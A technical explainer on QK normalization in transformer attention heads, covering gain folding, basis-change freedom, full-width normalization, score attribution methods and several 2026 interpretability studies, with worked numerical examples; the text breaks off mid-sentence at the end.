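The norm before the attention layer applies its gain g before W_Q and W_K, so the folded matrices W_Q diag(g) and W_K diag(g) should replace W_Q and W_K in the numerator and in both factors.

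The gains γ_q and γ_k act after the division, so the folded matrices Γ_q W_Q and Γ_k W_K belong in the numerator, but the norms ρ_i and κ_j must come from the unfolded W_Q and W_K. It is easy to compute the norms from the folded matrices by mistake, because this happens whenever the folded weights are loaded into code that normalizes its queries and keys.

The error can reverse a ranking. Take a query (2, 3, 0, 0), a key A = (3, 0, 0, 0) and a key B = (0, 3, 0, 0), with key gains (2, 1, 1, 1) and query gains of one:

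| | Key A | Key B |
|---|---|---|
| Key after the gain, before division | (6, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 3, 0, 0) |
| Correct key factor, from the unfolded key | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Correct score | 2.22 | 1.66 |
| Key factor computed from the folded key | 3 | 1.5 |
| Resulting score | 1.11 | 1.66 |

The head scores A above B, but the wrong calculation halves A's score and puts B first. The same mistake on the query side multiplies a whole row by one number, which preserves the ranking of keys but changes the predicted attention weights. If all the gains are equal, the wrong calculation removes them altogether. Comparing a few entries with scores recorded from a running model will catch either mistake.

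Without rotary encoding, the two gains enter the numerator only as the product γ_q ⊙ γ_k. *QK-Normed MLA* uses this to move both gains to the query side. Rotary encoding places the rotation R_τ between the gains. A gain can move across R_τ only if it has the same value in both coordinates of each pair that R_τ mixes, so in general Γ_q has to stay with W_Q and Γ_k with W_K.

### Fewer changes of basis leave the head unchanged

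In a plain head without rotary encoding, the coordinates of queries and keys are arbitrary. For any invertible matrix M, replacing W_K with M W_K and W_Q with M^-T W_Q, where M^-T is the transpose of M's inverse, leaves W_Q^T W_K unchanged. Analysts use this to choose coordinates that are easier to read.

Normalization removes most of the freedom to change queries and keys without changing their score, because the score now depends on their lengths as well as their dot product. The example head from the background section has query (4, 2, 0, 0) and key (3, 3, 0, 0). Doubling the query's first coordinate and halving the key's gives (8, 2, 0, 0) and (1.5, 3, 0, 0). The plain score is still 9, but the normalized score falls from 1.90 to 1.30.

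A change of basis preserves every normalized score only if it multiplies all query lengths by one factor and all key lengths by a possibly different factor. When the gains are equal, the only changes allowed are a rotation or reflection shared by queries and keys, and a separate overall rescaling of each. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) proves that RMSNorm with a single gain is compatible with every rotation, because rotation preserves length.

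Singular-value refactoring breaks this condition. It factors W_Q^T W_K into U S V^T, where U and V have perpendicular columns of length one and S is diagonal, and builds new query and key matrices from U sqrt(S) and V sqrt(S). The documentation for TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module* lists it as an experimental option, off by default, and describes the result as equivalent to the original. This is true for plain heads without rotary encoding, but with normalization the refactored weights define a different model.

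For example, let d_h = 2, W_Q = diag(4, 1) and W_K = diag(1, 1). The refactored matrices are both diag(2, 1), and the product is diag(4, 1) either way. Suppose the query token's input is (1, 1) and two key tokens have inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1):

| | First key | Second key | Attention on the first key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights, normalized | 1.37 | 0.34 | 74 percent |
| Refactored weights, normalized | 1.26 | 0.63 | 65 percent |

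The singular vectors still help describe the numerator, but the analyst can't load the refactored matrices into the model or compute ρ_i and κ_j from them.

Rotary encoding also restricts which changes of basis are allowed in plain heads. It rotates pairs of coordinates, each pair forming a plane with its own rotation speed, and a change of basis must not mix planes. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (Bento, 2026) finds that this leaves one rotation per plane and one rescaling per plane, with the query and key scaled inversely. Singular-value refactoring therefore fails even in a plain rotary head. *GaugeQuant* (2026), which looks for rotations that make weights easier to store at low precision, counts only the per-plane rotations and leaves them unused because they are too few to help.

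In a rotary head, normalization also rules out rescaling separate planes, because that changes the relative size of the coordinates. Unequal gains restrict the rotations further. For norms on the residual stream, Sweeney (2026) proved in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* that if every coordinate has a distinct gain, the only rotations or reflections compatible with the norm are those that reorder the coordinates and flip their signs. Coordinates with equal gains can still rotate among themselves.

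The same algebra applies to queries and keys. In a plane whose two gains differ, an analyst can rotate the query and key by 90 degrees and swap the gains, but no intermediate angle works. Because heads share gains in Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, the analyst has to make this change in every head of the layer at once.

Counting the continuous choices in a head with d_h = 128 shows how little freedom remains:

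| Head | Changes to W_Q and W_K that preserve every score | Free numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, no rotary encoding | Any invertible matrix | 16,384 |
| Plain, rotary encoding | A rotation and a rescaling per plane | 128 |
| Normalized, equal gains, no rotary encoding | One shared rotation, two overall rescalings | 8,130 |
| Normalized, equal gains, rotary encoding | One rotation per plane, two overall rescalings | 66 |
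| Normalized, unequal gains in every plane, rotary encoding | Two overall rescalings | 2 |

This loss of freedom makes individual coordinates meaningful. In a normalized rotary head with unequal gains, the 17th coordinate of a query, for example, is fixed up to quarter turns within its plane. In a plain head without rotary encoding, a statement about that coordinate means nothing, since another equally valid basis would give it a different role. Stored weights do contain tied gains, so it's worth checking for them first. Sweeney found single layers with up to 345 tied coordinates in the stream norms of five public checkpoints.

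Normalizing queries and keys does not affect W_V or W_O. The table of what a head writes once it attends is the same as in a plain head, and so is the freedom to change basis between values and outputs.

### A weights-only measure that partly carries over

Bento uses the remaining freedom to design a measure of how much a head's scores can depend on position. For each distance τ, it takes the squared size of the difference between the QK matrix at τ and the QK matrix at distance zero, then divides by the squared size of the matrix at distance zero. It averages the results over distances of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to the context length. A value of zero means that position can't affect the scores at any of those distances, whatever the input.

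In four plain rotary models of 135 million to 7 billion parameters, low values tended to occur in induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. The rank correlation between the measure and a behavioural test for induction ranged from -0.55 to -0.74. The ten strongest induction heads in each model were in the lowest 7 to 30 percent of values. Most heads in that range are not strong induction heads, so the measure can narrow the list of candidates but can't identify induction heads on its own.

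The measure is a ratio, so rescaling W_Q or W_K doesn't change it, which avoids the problem with raw size. For a normalized head, the matrix has to include the gains, which makes it W_Q^T Γ_q R_τ Γ_k W_K. The factors ρ_i and κ_j for a given pair of tokens are the same at every distance, so normalization doesn't change how much the pair's score varies with position relative to its value at distance zero. But the measure sums over all input directions and gives more weight to those that produce long queries and keys, and normalization cancels that length. Bento's correlations therefore may not hold in Qwen 3 or Gemma 3.

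### Full-width normalization ties the heads together

In the full-width form, which OLMoE, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 use, the score still splits into a numerator and two factors, but every head in a layer uses the same ρ_i and the same κ_j. With H query heads of equal width,

ρ_i^2 = (RMS(q_i, head 1)^2 + … + RMS(q_i, head H)^2) / H

The weights of one head are therefore not enough to compute its scores. *SwiftQK* addresses the same problem when a layer's heads are split across GPUs, so that no GPU can compute the RMS alone. The usual remedy is to exchange the full queries and keys. On four GPUs, the normalization and exchange took about 30 percent of the running time of OLMo 2 and OLMo 3. *SwiftQK* exchanges only each GPU's sum of squares. An analyst also needs only the sums of squares from the other heads.

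When heads share one RMS, the size of a head's W_Q regains some meaning because it sets the head's share of the total query size. Multiplying one head's W_Q by 10 changes the normalized queries of every head, although multiplying every head's W_Q by 10 has no effect. In a layer with two heads of width 4, if head 1 has the query (4, 2, 0, 0) and head 2 has (2, 0, 0, 0), the shared RMS is 1.73.

| Edit to head 1's query | Shared RMS | Head 1's scores | Head 2's scores |
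|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | unchanged | unchanged |
| Doubled | 3.24 | up 7 percent | down 47 percent |
| Set to zero | 0.71 | zero | up 145 percent |

Head 2's query never changed. The side effect is smaller with more heads. If 32 heads have queries of equal size, setting one to zero raises the other heads' scores by 1.6 percent. A model may have only 8 key heads, and zeroing one of those likewise raises the others' scores by 6.9 percent. An experiment that zeroes a head's queries at `hook_q` therefore measures the effect of that head mixed with small changes to every other head in the layer. Editing the query after normalization or editing the head's attention pattern avoids this.

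Tao and colleagues measured how much a trained model relies on these shares. In a 190-million-parameter model with full-width normalization, they swapped the lengths of key vectors between texts at the same position and kept each vector's direction. They did this after normalization, in all 12 layers, on 128 sequences of 512 tokens. Swapping the length of the whole key, all heads together, raised the loss by 0.00012, indistinguishable from zero. Swapping the length separately for each head raised it by 0.628. In a plain model of the same size, the same two swaps raised the loss by 0.188 and 0.769.

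The first result is almost guaranteed, because normalization makes whole keys nearly equal in length, with only small differences left by the gain. The second is more informative because it shows that the model uses how a key's length is divided among heads. One token can have a long key in one head and a short one in another, and applying the per-head formula to OLMo 2 would remove this information. The experiment used a small model trained on about 2 billion tokens, so the size of the effect may differ in a full-scale OLMo.

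### Build the table for a real head

For the first attention layer, the calculation needs only the embedding matrix E, with one column per token, and the layer's weights:

```
Q     = W_Q · diag(g) · E
K     = W_K · diag(g) · E
Q_hat = Γ_q · Q, with each column divided by the RMS of that column of Q
K_hat = Γ_k · K, with each column divided by the RMS of that column of K
table at distance τ = Q_hat^T · R_τ · K_hat / sqrt(d_h)
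```

With full-width normalization, each RMS covers the stacked columns of all heads. For OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, the formula has no diag(g) factor. The result is exact, apart from ε and rounding, if the projections have no biases and the residual stream at this point contains only the token embedding.

The normalized table is no harder to store or search than an unnormalized one. It is still a product of two thin matrices, so its rank is at most d_h. With 50,000 tokens and d_h = 128, Q_hat and K_hat have 6.4 million entries each, while the full table has 2.5 billion. An analyst can store just the two thin matrices and compute rows of the table as needed.

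In deeper layers, the natural rows and columns are features instead of tokens, and the resulting table can be misleading even for plain heads. *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning* builds such a table for three layers of GPT-2 Small, with an entry for each query feature, key feature and head. Its largest entries are misleading because they are computed as if each feature had size one, whereas real features can be much larger or smaller, and because some pairs with large entries never occur together in text. The project trained a mask to remove pairs that didn't affect the attention pattern. The mask could remove more than 99.9 percent of about 69 million entries, leaving between 25,000 and 51,000.

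Normalization makes the first problem worse, because a feature's effect depends on what else is in the query. Suppose a feature contributes (4, 0, 0, 0) to a query. If the query contains nothing else, its RMS is 2 and the normalized contribution is (2, 0, 0, 0). If other features add (0, 8, 0, 0), the RMS rises to 4.47 and the contribution shrinks to (0.89, 0, 0, 0). Dividing a feature's row by its own RMS would describe a query that contains only that feature, which rarely occurs.

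To make the table more realistic, the analyst can multiply each numerator for unit-sized features by typical feature sizes and a typical value of 1/(ρ_i κ_j), all measured on text where both features are active. The entries are then averages over that text, so they can't be computed from the weights alone. For a single prompt, the analyst can instead use the factors measured at the two positions.

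## Attribute one attention score to its causes and test the result

On a single prompt, the two normalizing factors are measured numbers, and the remaining task is to divide one attention score among the features that produced it. In a plain head, an analyst can add up dot products, take gradients, or remove a feature and see how far the score falls. All three methods give the same number for a query-side feature because the score is linear in the query when the key is fixed. With QK normalization, their results differ, sometimes in sign.

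### Expand the score into pairs of features

Kamath and colleagues call their method QK attribution. They train a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at each layer and use it to split the stream at the query and key positions into parts. The parts at each position are the active features (each a fixed direction multiplied by its current strength), a constant bias vector, and an error vector for whatever the features miss. Multiplying out the score, as in the background section, gives one term for each pair of a query-side part and a key-side part. The analyst sorts the terms by size and reads the feature labels on each side.

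Terms that involve the bias can also be informative. One prompt asked Claude 3.5 Haiku what year World War II ended and gave three lettered options. In the heads that attended to the right option, "correct answer" features on the key side interacted with the query-side bias. Because the bias is the same for every query, Kamath and colleagues infer that these heads tend to attend to correct answers in general, and do so more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer.

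If a normalization comes before W_Q and W_K, they advise first passing each feature vector through a linearization of it. Linearization could mean either the derivative of the normalization at the observed vector or multiplication by the observed value of 1/RMS. The derivative of RMSNorm maps the observed vector to zero, so only multiplication gives terms that sum to the score, and in practice the advice means freezing the denominator.

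QK normalization comes after W_Q and W_K, so a feature goes through the projection first and the division second. Let a_m be one part of the head's input at the query position and b_n one part at the key position. With the factorised score from the previous section, the term for this pair is

F_mn = a_m^T W_Q^T Γ_q R_τ Γ_k W_K b_n / (ρ_i κ_j sqrt(d_h))

This is frozen-denominator attribution with the measured ρ_i and κ_j, and the terms still sum exactly to the score. The example head from the background section had plain terms of 6, 0, 1 and 2. Dividing them by ρ_i κ_j = 4.74 gives 1.26, 0, 0.21 and 0.42, which sum to the normalized score of 1.90, up to rounding.

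The division leaves the order of the terms within one score unchanged, but comparing terms across positions requires each key's own κ_j.

### Three methods, three answers

The frozen terms describe how the score adds up, but they no longer predict how it would change without a feature. For example, a head with d_h = 2, gains of one and no rotation might have a query with two parts, (3, 0) + (0, 4), and a key of (1, 0). The cosine between query and key is 3/5 = 0.6, and the score is a fixed multiple of it.

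| Method | First part, (3, 0) | Second part, (0, 4) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen-denominator attribution | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Gradient times input | 0.384 | -0.384 | 0 |
| Removal and recomputation (fall in the cosine) | 0.6 | -0.4 | 0.2 |

The second part is perpendicular to the key, so it adds nothing to the dot product and its frozen attribution is zero. But it lowers the score by making the query longer. Removing it cuts the query's length from 5 to 3 and leaves the dot product at 3, so the cosine rises from 0.6 to 1.

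Removing one component at a time gives the true effect of each removal, but these effects don't add up to the score. Each removal changes the divisor for the remaining components, and summing the effects counts those changes separately.

The frozen term and the true effect differ by an amount the analyst can calculate without running the model again. Write F(a) for the sum of all frozen terms that involve a query-side part a, and ρ' for the query factor without that part. The score after removal is

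s' = (s - F(a)) · ρ / ρ'

so the frozen attribution exceeds the true fall in the score by

F(a) - (s - s') = (s - F(a)) · (ρ / ρ' - 1)

For the second part above, this is 0.6 · (5/3 - 1) = 0.4. The same formulas hold on the key side with κ in place of ρ.

The error depends on how much of the query's length the part supplies. If a part is perpendicular to the rest and supplies 1 percent of the query's squared length, removing it scales up the remaining score by 0.5 percent. The increase is 5.4 percent if the part supplies 10 percent of the squared length, and 41 percent if it supplies 50 percent. Frozen attribution therefore predicts the effect of removing one small feature well, but is poor at predicting the effect of removing a large feature or a whole group.

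Frozen attributions can also misstate relative importance. In the four-coordinate example head, the query parts (4, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0, 0) have frozen attributions of 1.26 and 0.63, but removing either one alone lowers the score by 0.48.

### Why gradient times input sums to zero

Gradient times input multiplies each part of the query by the derivative of the score with respect to the query. In a plain head this recovers the ordinary dot-product terms. Under QK normalization, rescaling the whole query leaves the score unchanged, so for any positive number t,

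s(t q, k) = s(q, k)

The right-hand side doesn't depend on t, so the derivative of the left-hand side with respect to t must be zero. At t = 1, the chain rule gives

q · ∇_q s = 0

If q is the sum of parts a_1 + a_2 + …, the same equation becomes

a_1 · ∇_q s + a_2 · ∇_q s + … = 0

The gradient-times-input attributions for the query sum to zero whatever the score is, because the score doesn't depend on the query's length. The same is true for the key.

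Working out the derivative shows what the numbers mean. With a now standing for the part as it appears in the query, after W_Q,

G(a) = F(a) - s · (a · q) / |q|^2

The fraction is the part's share of the query's squared length. The frozen terms sum to s and the shares sum to one, so subtracting s times each part's share from its frozen term leaves values that sum to zero. When the score is positive, a part gets a positive value only if its share of the score is larger than its share of the squared length.

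In the four-coordinate head, the first query part supplies 67 percent of the score and 80 percent of the query's squared length. It has the largest frozen attribution in the query, but its gradient attribution is -0.25. The negative sign is correct for small changes in the part's strength. In this case it is also correct for a large change, since doubling the part lowered the score from 1.90 to 1.71.

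For small changes, the gradient also predicts the size of the effect accurately. Shrinking the second part of the two-coordinate query by a tenth raises the cosine by 0.040, and the gradient predicts 0.038. The gradient is less accurate for whole deletions. Removing the first part lowers the cosine by 0.6, but the gradient predicts a drop of 0.384.

A few details change the sum slightly:

- With the constant ε included, the attributions sum to s · ε / ρ^2 instead of zero. For a query with an RMS of 0.01 and ε = 10^-6, that is 1 percent of the score.
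- If W_Q has a bias, the bias counts as one of the parts.
- With full-width normalization, attributions over parts of the residual stream still sum to zero, but attributions over parts of one head's query do not, because the other heads supply some of the length. In the earlier two-head example, the first head's parts sum to 17 percent of its score.

Heads without QK normalization have the same problem when gradients pass through the RMSNorm before the attention layer. The usual fix is to stop the gradient at the divisor, which makes gradient times input equal to frozen-denominator attribution again. In a model with QK normalization, the gradient must also stop at ρ_i and κ_j. Code written for older models may stop it only at the earlier norm and so produce attributions that cancel.

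Integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a straight path from a baseline to the actual input, don't solve this if the baseline is a zero query. The normalized score is almost constant along that path except very close to zero, where ε matters. In the two-coordinate example, the two parts receive 3.62 and -3.02 with ε = 10^-6, and 3.18 and -2.58 with ε = 10^-5. Both pairs sum to the correct 0.6, but the individual values depend on a constant that has almost no effect on the actual score.

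### Patch before the normalization to test a removal

An edit to the query at `hook_q`, before the normalization, measures something different from the same edit at `hook_rot_q`, after it.

Subtracting (0, 4) from the query at `hook_q` lets the model recompute the divisor, and the cosine rises to 1. Subtracting the same part after normalization, where it is (0, 0.8) in units of the query's length, doesn't change the divisor, and the cosine stays at 0.6. The second result agrees with the frozen attribution, but it would for any feature in any head because both calculations hold the divisor fixed, so this agreement isn't evidence that the attribution predicts the effect of removing a feature. Subtracting after normalization also makes the query shorter than any the normalization would produce with gains of one.

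To edit a feature at `hook_q`, the analyst needs it in the units the head receives. In a model with an RMSNorm before attention, a part a of the residual stream enters the query as W_Q (g ⊙ a) / RMS(z_i), where g is that norm's gain and RMS(z_i) its measured divisor. Removing the part from the stream also changes RMS(z_i), but that divisor cancels from the scores, so editing the stream gives the same score as editing at `hook_q`. But the stream edit also affects the values, the other heads and every later layer. Kamath and colleagues avoided these side effects by scaling features only inside the QK circuits of the heads they studied.

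When several query heads share one key head, an edit at `hook_k` changes the scores of every query head in the group. To test one query head, the analyst can compute the edited key separately and replace only that head's scores.

Removing part of a query multiplies all of its remaining scores by the same ρ / ρ', so the frozen calculation gets the order of the keys right and only the spacing between their scores wrong. Removing part of a key rescales only that key's score, which can change the order. Suppose the query is (1, 0) and two keys are A = (3, 0) + (0, 4) and B = (1, 1), with cosines of 0.6 and 0.71. Frozen attribution assigns (0, 4) a contribution of zero, but removing it from A raises A's cosine to 1, above B's.

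Replacing a part of the query, instead of removing it, avoids much of the rescaling. If (0, 4) is replaced with (0, -4), the query keeps its length and the cosine stays at 0.6. This tests how the head responds to different content of the same size, rather than to a query with less content, so it is usually the better way to study what a feature contains.

### How changes in length make a head switch tokens

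Before QK normalization became common, Menary, Kaski and Freitas (2024) examined the problem of a shared divisor in *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces*. They studied heads that should depend on only one kind of information, such as a token's position. A norm before the attention layer divides by the length of the entire residual stream, so unrelated information affects the query and key. They prove that a head can avoid this interference only if each kind of information occupies its own subspace, perpendicular to the others, and always has the same length there. If the normalization comes after the projections, linearly independent subspaces are enough, because W_Q can discard the irrelevant ones before the division.

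That result applies to what W_Q discards. Two features that both reach the query, like (3, 0) and (0, 4), still interfere.

Menary and colleagues also worked out when such interference makes a head attend to the wrong token. Changes in the keys' lengths can do this because each key's length scales only its own score, whereas a change in the query's length scales all the scores together and can't change which is largest. For example, if a head's top two scores are 12 and 10, and the top key shrinks by 10 percent while the other grows by 10 percent, the scores become 10.8 and 11. If the head had put nearly all its weight on the first token, its attention jumps to the second. Menary and colleagues call this jump circuit collapse.

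They measured how easily this happens in small transformers trained to add and subtract integers. The main model had 10 layers with 12 heads each and was trained on sums of three, four or six numbers with two or three digits. They took the version with a norm before attention and added random noise to the lengths of its queries and keys, testing each layer separately. At 11 percent noise, 1 percent of the concentrated attention patterns collapsed. Two model variants reached that rate at 7.5 and 5.5 percent noise. The abstract summarises this as a 1 percent collapse rate when lengths change by up to about 10 percent.

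Changes of that size are within the normal range, since 90 percent of the input vectors the model's heads attended to had lengths within 20 percent of the median. But the experiments used artificial noise and did not observe interference between real features. Collapse was also not the main source of damage. Noise of only 1 percent in all layers at once cut per-token accuracy by about 10 percent or more. When the noise was limited to queries and keys, most of the damage came from heads with spread-out attention, although those heads may simply be more important.

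The 1 percent rate doesn't apply to Qwen 3 or Gemma 3. Their per-head normalization would remove this noise if it entered before the division, apart from the effect of ε. A change in a key's direction can still make one of their heads switch tokens, as when A overtook B above.

Isolating information more easily did not make the arithmetic models better. Menary and colleagues compared the main model with one that normalized queries, keys and values after the projections and had no norm before attention:

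| Test | Norm before attention | Norm after the projections |
|---|---|---|
| Sums like those in training | 91.4 percent | 91.0 percent |
| Sums of five numbers | 87.5 percent | 82.5 percent |
| Sums of seven to nine numbers | 66.7 percent | 46.8 percent |

Most current models keep the norm before attention and add norms to the queries and keys but not the values, so neither column describes them exactly.

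### Score decomposition in the studies of 2026

Three studies from 2026 split attention scores into components and then tested the results by intervention. Two of them included models with QK normalization, and their equations hold for these models when computed with the queries and keys that enter the dot product.

Lee and colleagues look for features without a sparse autoencoder. They pair each query with one key that matches it on some property and one that doesn't, holding other properties constant. For each kind of pair, they average the outer product of query and key over many examples, then subtract one average matrix from the other. The singular vectors of the difference give the directions in query space and key space that carry the property. Projecting a query onto these directions splits it into parts labeled by property and a remainder, and each part's dot product with the key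 is its contribution to the score.

They applied this to Llama 3.1-8B Instruct, which has no QK normalization, and Qwen 3-4B Instruct, which does. Their derivation defines the query as W_Q x, without the division used in QK normalization. But the split only requires the score to be linear in the query, and the score is still linear in the normalized query. For Qwen, the parts therefore sum exactly to the score if the vectors are taken after normalization. Tracing a part further back to the residual stream requires ρ_i.

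To test causation, they swap the identified part of one token's key with that of another and measure how much attention moves. In one experiment, they studied heads that pick out items of a requested category from a list. Across 1,000 test prompts, swapping a five-dimensional part that encodes category moved attention from one item to the other far more than swapping a random five-dimensional part did, though some attention stayed on the original item. In another experiment, they paired nine objects with nine boxes in each prompt and asked which box held a given object. A part of two or three dimensions encoded the object's place in the order, and a part of nine or ten dimensions encoded its identity. Swapping both parts moved most of the attention, while swapping random parts of the same size had a negligible effect.

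Exchanging a property between two tokens' keys works well in models with QK normalization. If both tokens carry the property with equal strength, the exchange preserves the keys' lengths before the gain, so it makes little difference whether the exchange happens before or after the division. If the strengths differ, an exchange before the normalization rescales everything else in the key.

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces a separate circuit for each prompt with a method called ACC++. The method splits an attention score by the component that wrote each part of the residual stream and by the singular direction of the QK matrix through which the head reads that part. It then uses integrated gradients through the softmax to rank these pieces by their effect on the attention weight. This avoids the problem described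 earlier because the integration path starts from zero scores rather than a zero query. A piece that adds the same amount to the score at every position gets no credit. ACC++ removes the top-ranked piece, recomputes the softmax, and repeats until the weight falls below a threshold.

The tests covered GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, none of which normalizes queries and keys. The method folds biases and rotary encoding into the token vectors so that each head needs only one matrix. An analyst could treat QK normalization in a similar way, by folding the gains into the weights and dividing by the measured normalization factors. The removal loop recomputes the softmax from the sum of the remaining pieces, so in a normalized head it would also have to multiply that sum by ρ / ρ' after each query-side removal, or by the matching key factor at every position after each key-side removal.

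Recomputing the softmax made a large difference to the circuits. An earlier version of the method used a linear stand-in for attention and did not pair components with directions. On sentences that introduce two people and break off just as one of them gives something to the other, so that the model should supply the recipient's name, the average circuit sizes were:

| Model | Connections, earlier method | Connections, ACC++ |
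|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 639 | 154 |
| Pythia-160M | 354 | 147 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 7,086 | 215 |

By construction, the smaller sets are still enough to bring each traced attention weight below the threshold. Franco and colleagues removed some of the selected pieces from the running models. Removing them changed task performance more than removing random pieces did. The edited stream vectors still had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 with the originals.

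The circuits differed between prompts for the same task. In GPT-2 Small, they fell into two groups by the order of the two names, and one head that copies the answer received very different inputs in each group. An attribution therefore explains a score only for the prompt it was computed on, and the analyst has to repeat it on other wordings before describing what the head does in general.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, split the change in a score between two runs. They added a vector representing a concept to the residual stream at one of ten token positions, or made no change, and asked the model to name the position or answer "none". For a key k and query q, with superscript 0 for the unedited run and I for the edited one, the change in the score is

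Δs = (Δk · q^I + k^0 · Δq) / sqrt(d_h)

The split is exact, but it assigns the product of the key and query changes entirely to the key term. If a one-coordinate key goes from 2 to 5 and the query from 3 to 4, their product rises by 14. The equation assigns 12 to the key and 2 to the query. Assigning the product of the changes to the query term instead would be equally valid and would give 9 and 5. Zou and colleagues found that removing the key term hurt the model's ability to locate the edit more than removing the query term did, in every model and concept group. The choice of split may account for some of that difference.

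They then asked why models locate some concepts better than others. In 32 heads per model that influence whether the model reports an edit, they compared high-accuracy with low-accuracy concepts. They measured the size of the main pattern of key changes and how strongly the query projects onto it:

| Model | QK normalization | Ratio of key-change sizes | Ratio of query projections |
|---|---|---|---|
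| Qwen3-4B | Yes | 1.22 | 1.80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 1.08 | 1.20 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Yes | 1.14 | 1.55 |

The groups differed more in alignment than in size. Normalization probably explains part of this in Qwen and Gemma, because it fixes the length of every key before the gain and so limits how large a key change can be. Llama has no such limit but still shows a weaker form of the pattern, so normalization can't be the whole explanation. These ratios are correlations, and the study did not manipulate alignment directly.

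Its main interventions acted on head outputs and attention weights, downstream of the normalization, so they don't require choosing between `hook_q` and `hook_rot_q`. Restoring 32 selected heads to their unedited outputs raised the share of "none" answers from 37.7 to 81.5 percent in Qwen, from 25.3 to 60.7 percent in Llama and from 23.8 to 80.7 percent in Gemma. One or two heads in a later layer helped select the position the model named. When Zou and colleagues redirected those heads' attention to a different candidate, Qwen, Llama and Gemma named the new position in 63, 70 and 36 percent of trials, and the true position in 2, 4 and 28 percent.

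They also tested random vectors of the same length as the concept vectors, to control for size. These led to correct answers in only 0.8, 6.7 and 0 percent of trials, compared with 48, 72 and 84 percent for concept vectors with the same digit labels. Attribution under QK normalization needs a similar control, since any sufficiently long vector added to a query or key will change its scores.

### A procedure for one score

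The choice of method depends on the question:

| Question | Method | Where to act |
|---|---|---|
| Which features add up to this score? | Frozen-denominator attribution | No edit; use the measured ρ_i and κ_j |
| Would a slightly stronger feature raise the score? | Gradient times input, with the gradient passing through the divisors | Before the normalization |
| What would the score be without this feature? | Removal and recomputation | `hook_q` or `hook_k` |
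| Does the feature's content matter, apart from its size? | Replacement with a part of equal length | `hook_q` or `hook_k` |
| Does the head's choice of position affect the answer? | Redirected attention | `hook_pattern` |

For a single score in a model with per-head normalization, the steps are:

1. Record the query and key before and after the normalization, compute ρ_i and κ_j, and check that the formula reproduces the model's score.

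2. List the frozen terms, including those for the bias and the error, and check that they sum to the score. If the error terms are large, the features don't explain the score well enough to continue.

3. Make a second list of the parts that supply the most squared length to the query and to the key. The list of frozen terms alone would miss a part like (0, 4), which has a frozen attribution of zero and a large removal effect.

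4. Calculate the removal effect of every part near the top of either list with the formula for s'. This needs only dot products among the parts and takes no further runs of the model.

5. Confirm the most important effects by editing `hook_q` or `hook_k` in the running model. Compare each with a random part that supplies the same share of the squared length. Record the change in the attention weight as well as in the score, because other positions compete for the same attention.

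6. If the attention changes and the model's answer doesn't, repeat the test with the attention patterns of all other heads fixed at their original values. Kamath and colleagues had to edit roughly 3 to 10 percent of a model's heads to stop it repeating a name, and they suspect that later heads compensated for the edited ones. With the other patterns fixed, fewer than half as many heads were enough.

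7. Report the frozen attribution, the removal effect and the ratio ρ / ρ' (or κ / κ') side by side. For the second part of the two-coordinate query, the entry would be a frozen attribution of 0, a removal effect of -0.4 and a ratio of 1.67. For a group of features, report the effect of removing them together as well as the sum of the separate effects.

Shapley values are useful when the values assigned to the parts must both reflect removals and add up to the score. They average each part's effect over every order of removal. In the two-coordinate example, removing the first part lowers the cosine by 0.6 if it goes first and by 1 if it goes second, so its value is 0.8. Removing the second part raises the cosine by 0.4 if it goes first and has no effect if it goes second, so its value is -0.2. The two values sum to the original cosine of 0.6. The number of orders grows very quickly with the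 number of parts, so exact calculation is practical for a handful of feature groups, but hundreds of separate features require sampling the orders.

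## Judge how sharply a normalized head can attend

QK normalization fixes the length of every query and key, which discards information that a plain head uses. In a plain head, a query's length affects the head's sharpness at that position, meaning how much it concentrates attention on a few tokens. A key's length affects how strongly its token counts for every query. A normalized head loses most of both signals, and its scores have a ceiling that depends on its learned gains.

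### Query length and key length do different things

A plain attention score is a product of two lengths and a cosine:

s_ij = |q_i| |k_j| cos θ_ij / sqrt(d_h)

The query's length multiplies all the scores for that query. As the background section showed, doubling scores of 9, 8 and 6 raises the top weight from 70.5 to 87.9 percent, so a token with a longer query attends more sharply than one with a shorter query in the same direction.

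A key's length multiplies only its own token's score, but does so for every query. Doubling the third key's length changes the scores from 9, 8 and 6 to 9, 8 and 12, which raises the third token's weight from 3.5 to 93.6 percent. *QUEST* (Govindarajan, Sidén and colleagues, 2026) describes how a long key can "steal attention globally" in this way.

Lengthening a key raises its score only for queries at less than a right angle to it. If a key's score is -6, doubling the key's length makes the score -12, and the token gets less attention. Negative scores are common in some plain models. *Attention under Bounded Key-Query Similarity* (Chen, Feng et al., 2026) reports the cosine between the average query and the average key at four layers of two plain 8-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.1 and Ministral 3. It was between -0.58 and -0.73. The average dot product over all pairs equals the dot product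 of the averages, so the average score in these layers is negative, and a longer key often gets less attention.

### What the gains can restore

Per-head normalization with gains of one gives every query and key the length sqrt(d_h). Learned gains are the same for every token, so they can make a vector's length depend on its direction but can't recover the length it had before normalization. For example, if d_h = 4 and the query gains are (3, 1, 1, 1), a query along the first coordinate ends up with length 6 and a query along the second with length 2. The gains triple the first query's scores and leave the second's unchanged. But the queries (1, 0, 0, 0) and (10, 0, 0, 0), which differ only in length before normalization, both become (6, 0, 0, 0).

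Even with gains of one, a head that normalizes both queries and keys can attend softly for some tokens and sharply for others, up to a limit. A query can place part of its fixed length in a direction where the keys don't differ. That part adds the same amount to every score, so it doesn't affect the softmax output. If it takes up three quarters of the squared length, the rest of the query has half the full length, and the differences between scores are half as large as they could be. Govindarajan and colleagues argue that normalizing both queries and keys forces all tokens to have the same sharpness, which is therefore too strong.

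### Models use the lengths but can train without them

The length-swapping experiment by Tao and colleagues, described earlier for keys, also covered queries. It compared a plain model with one that had full-width normalization, each with 190 million parameters:

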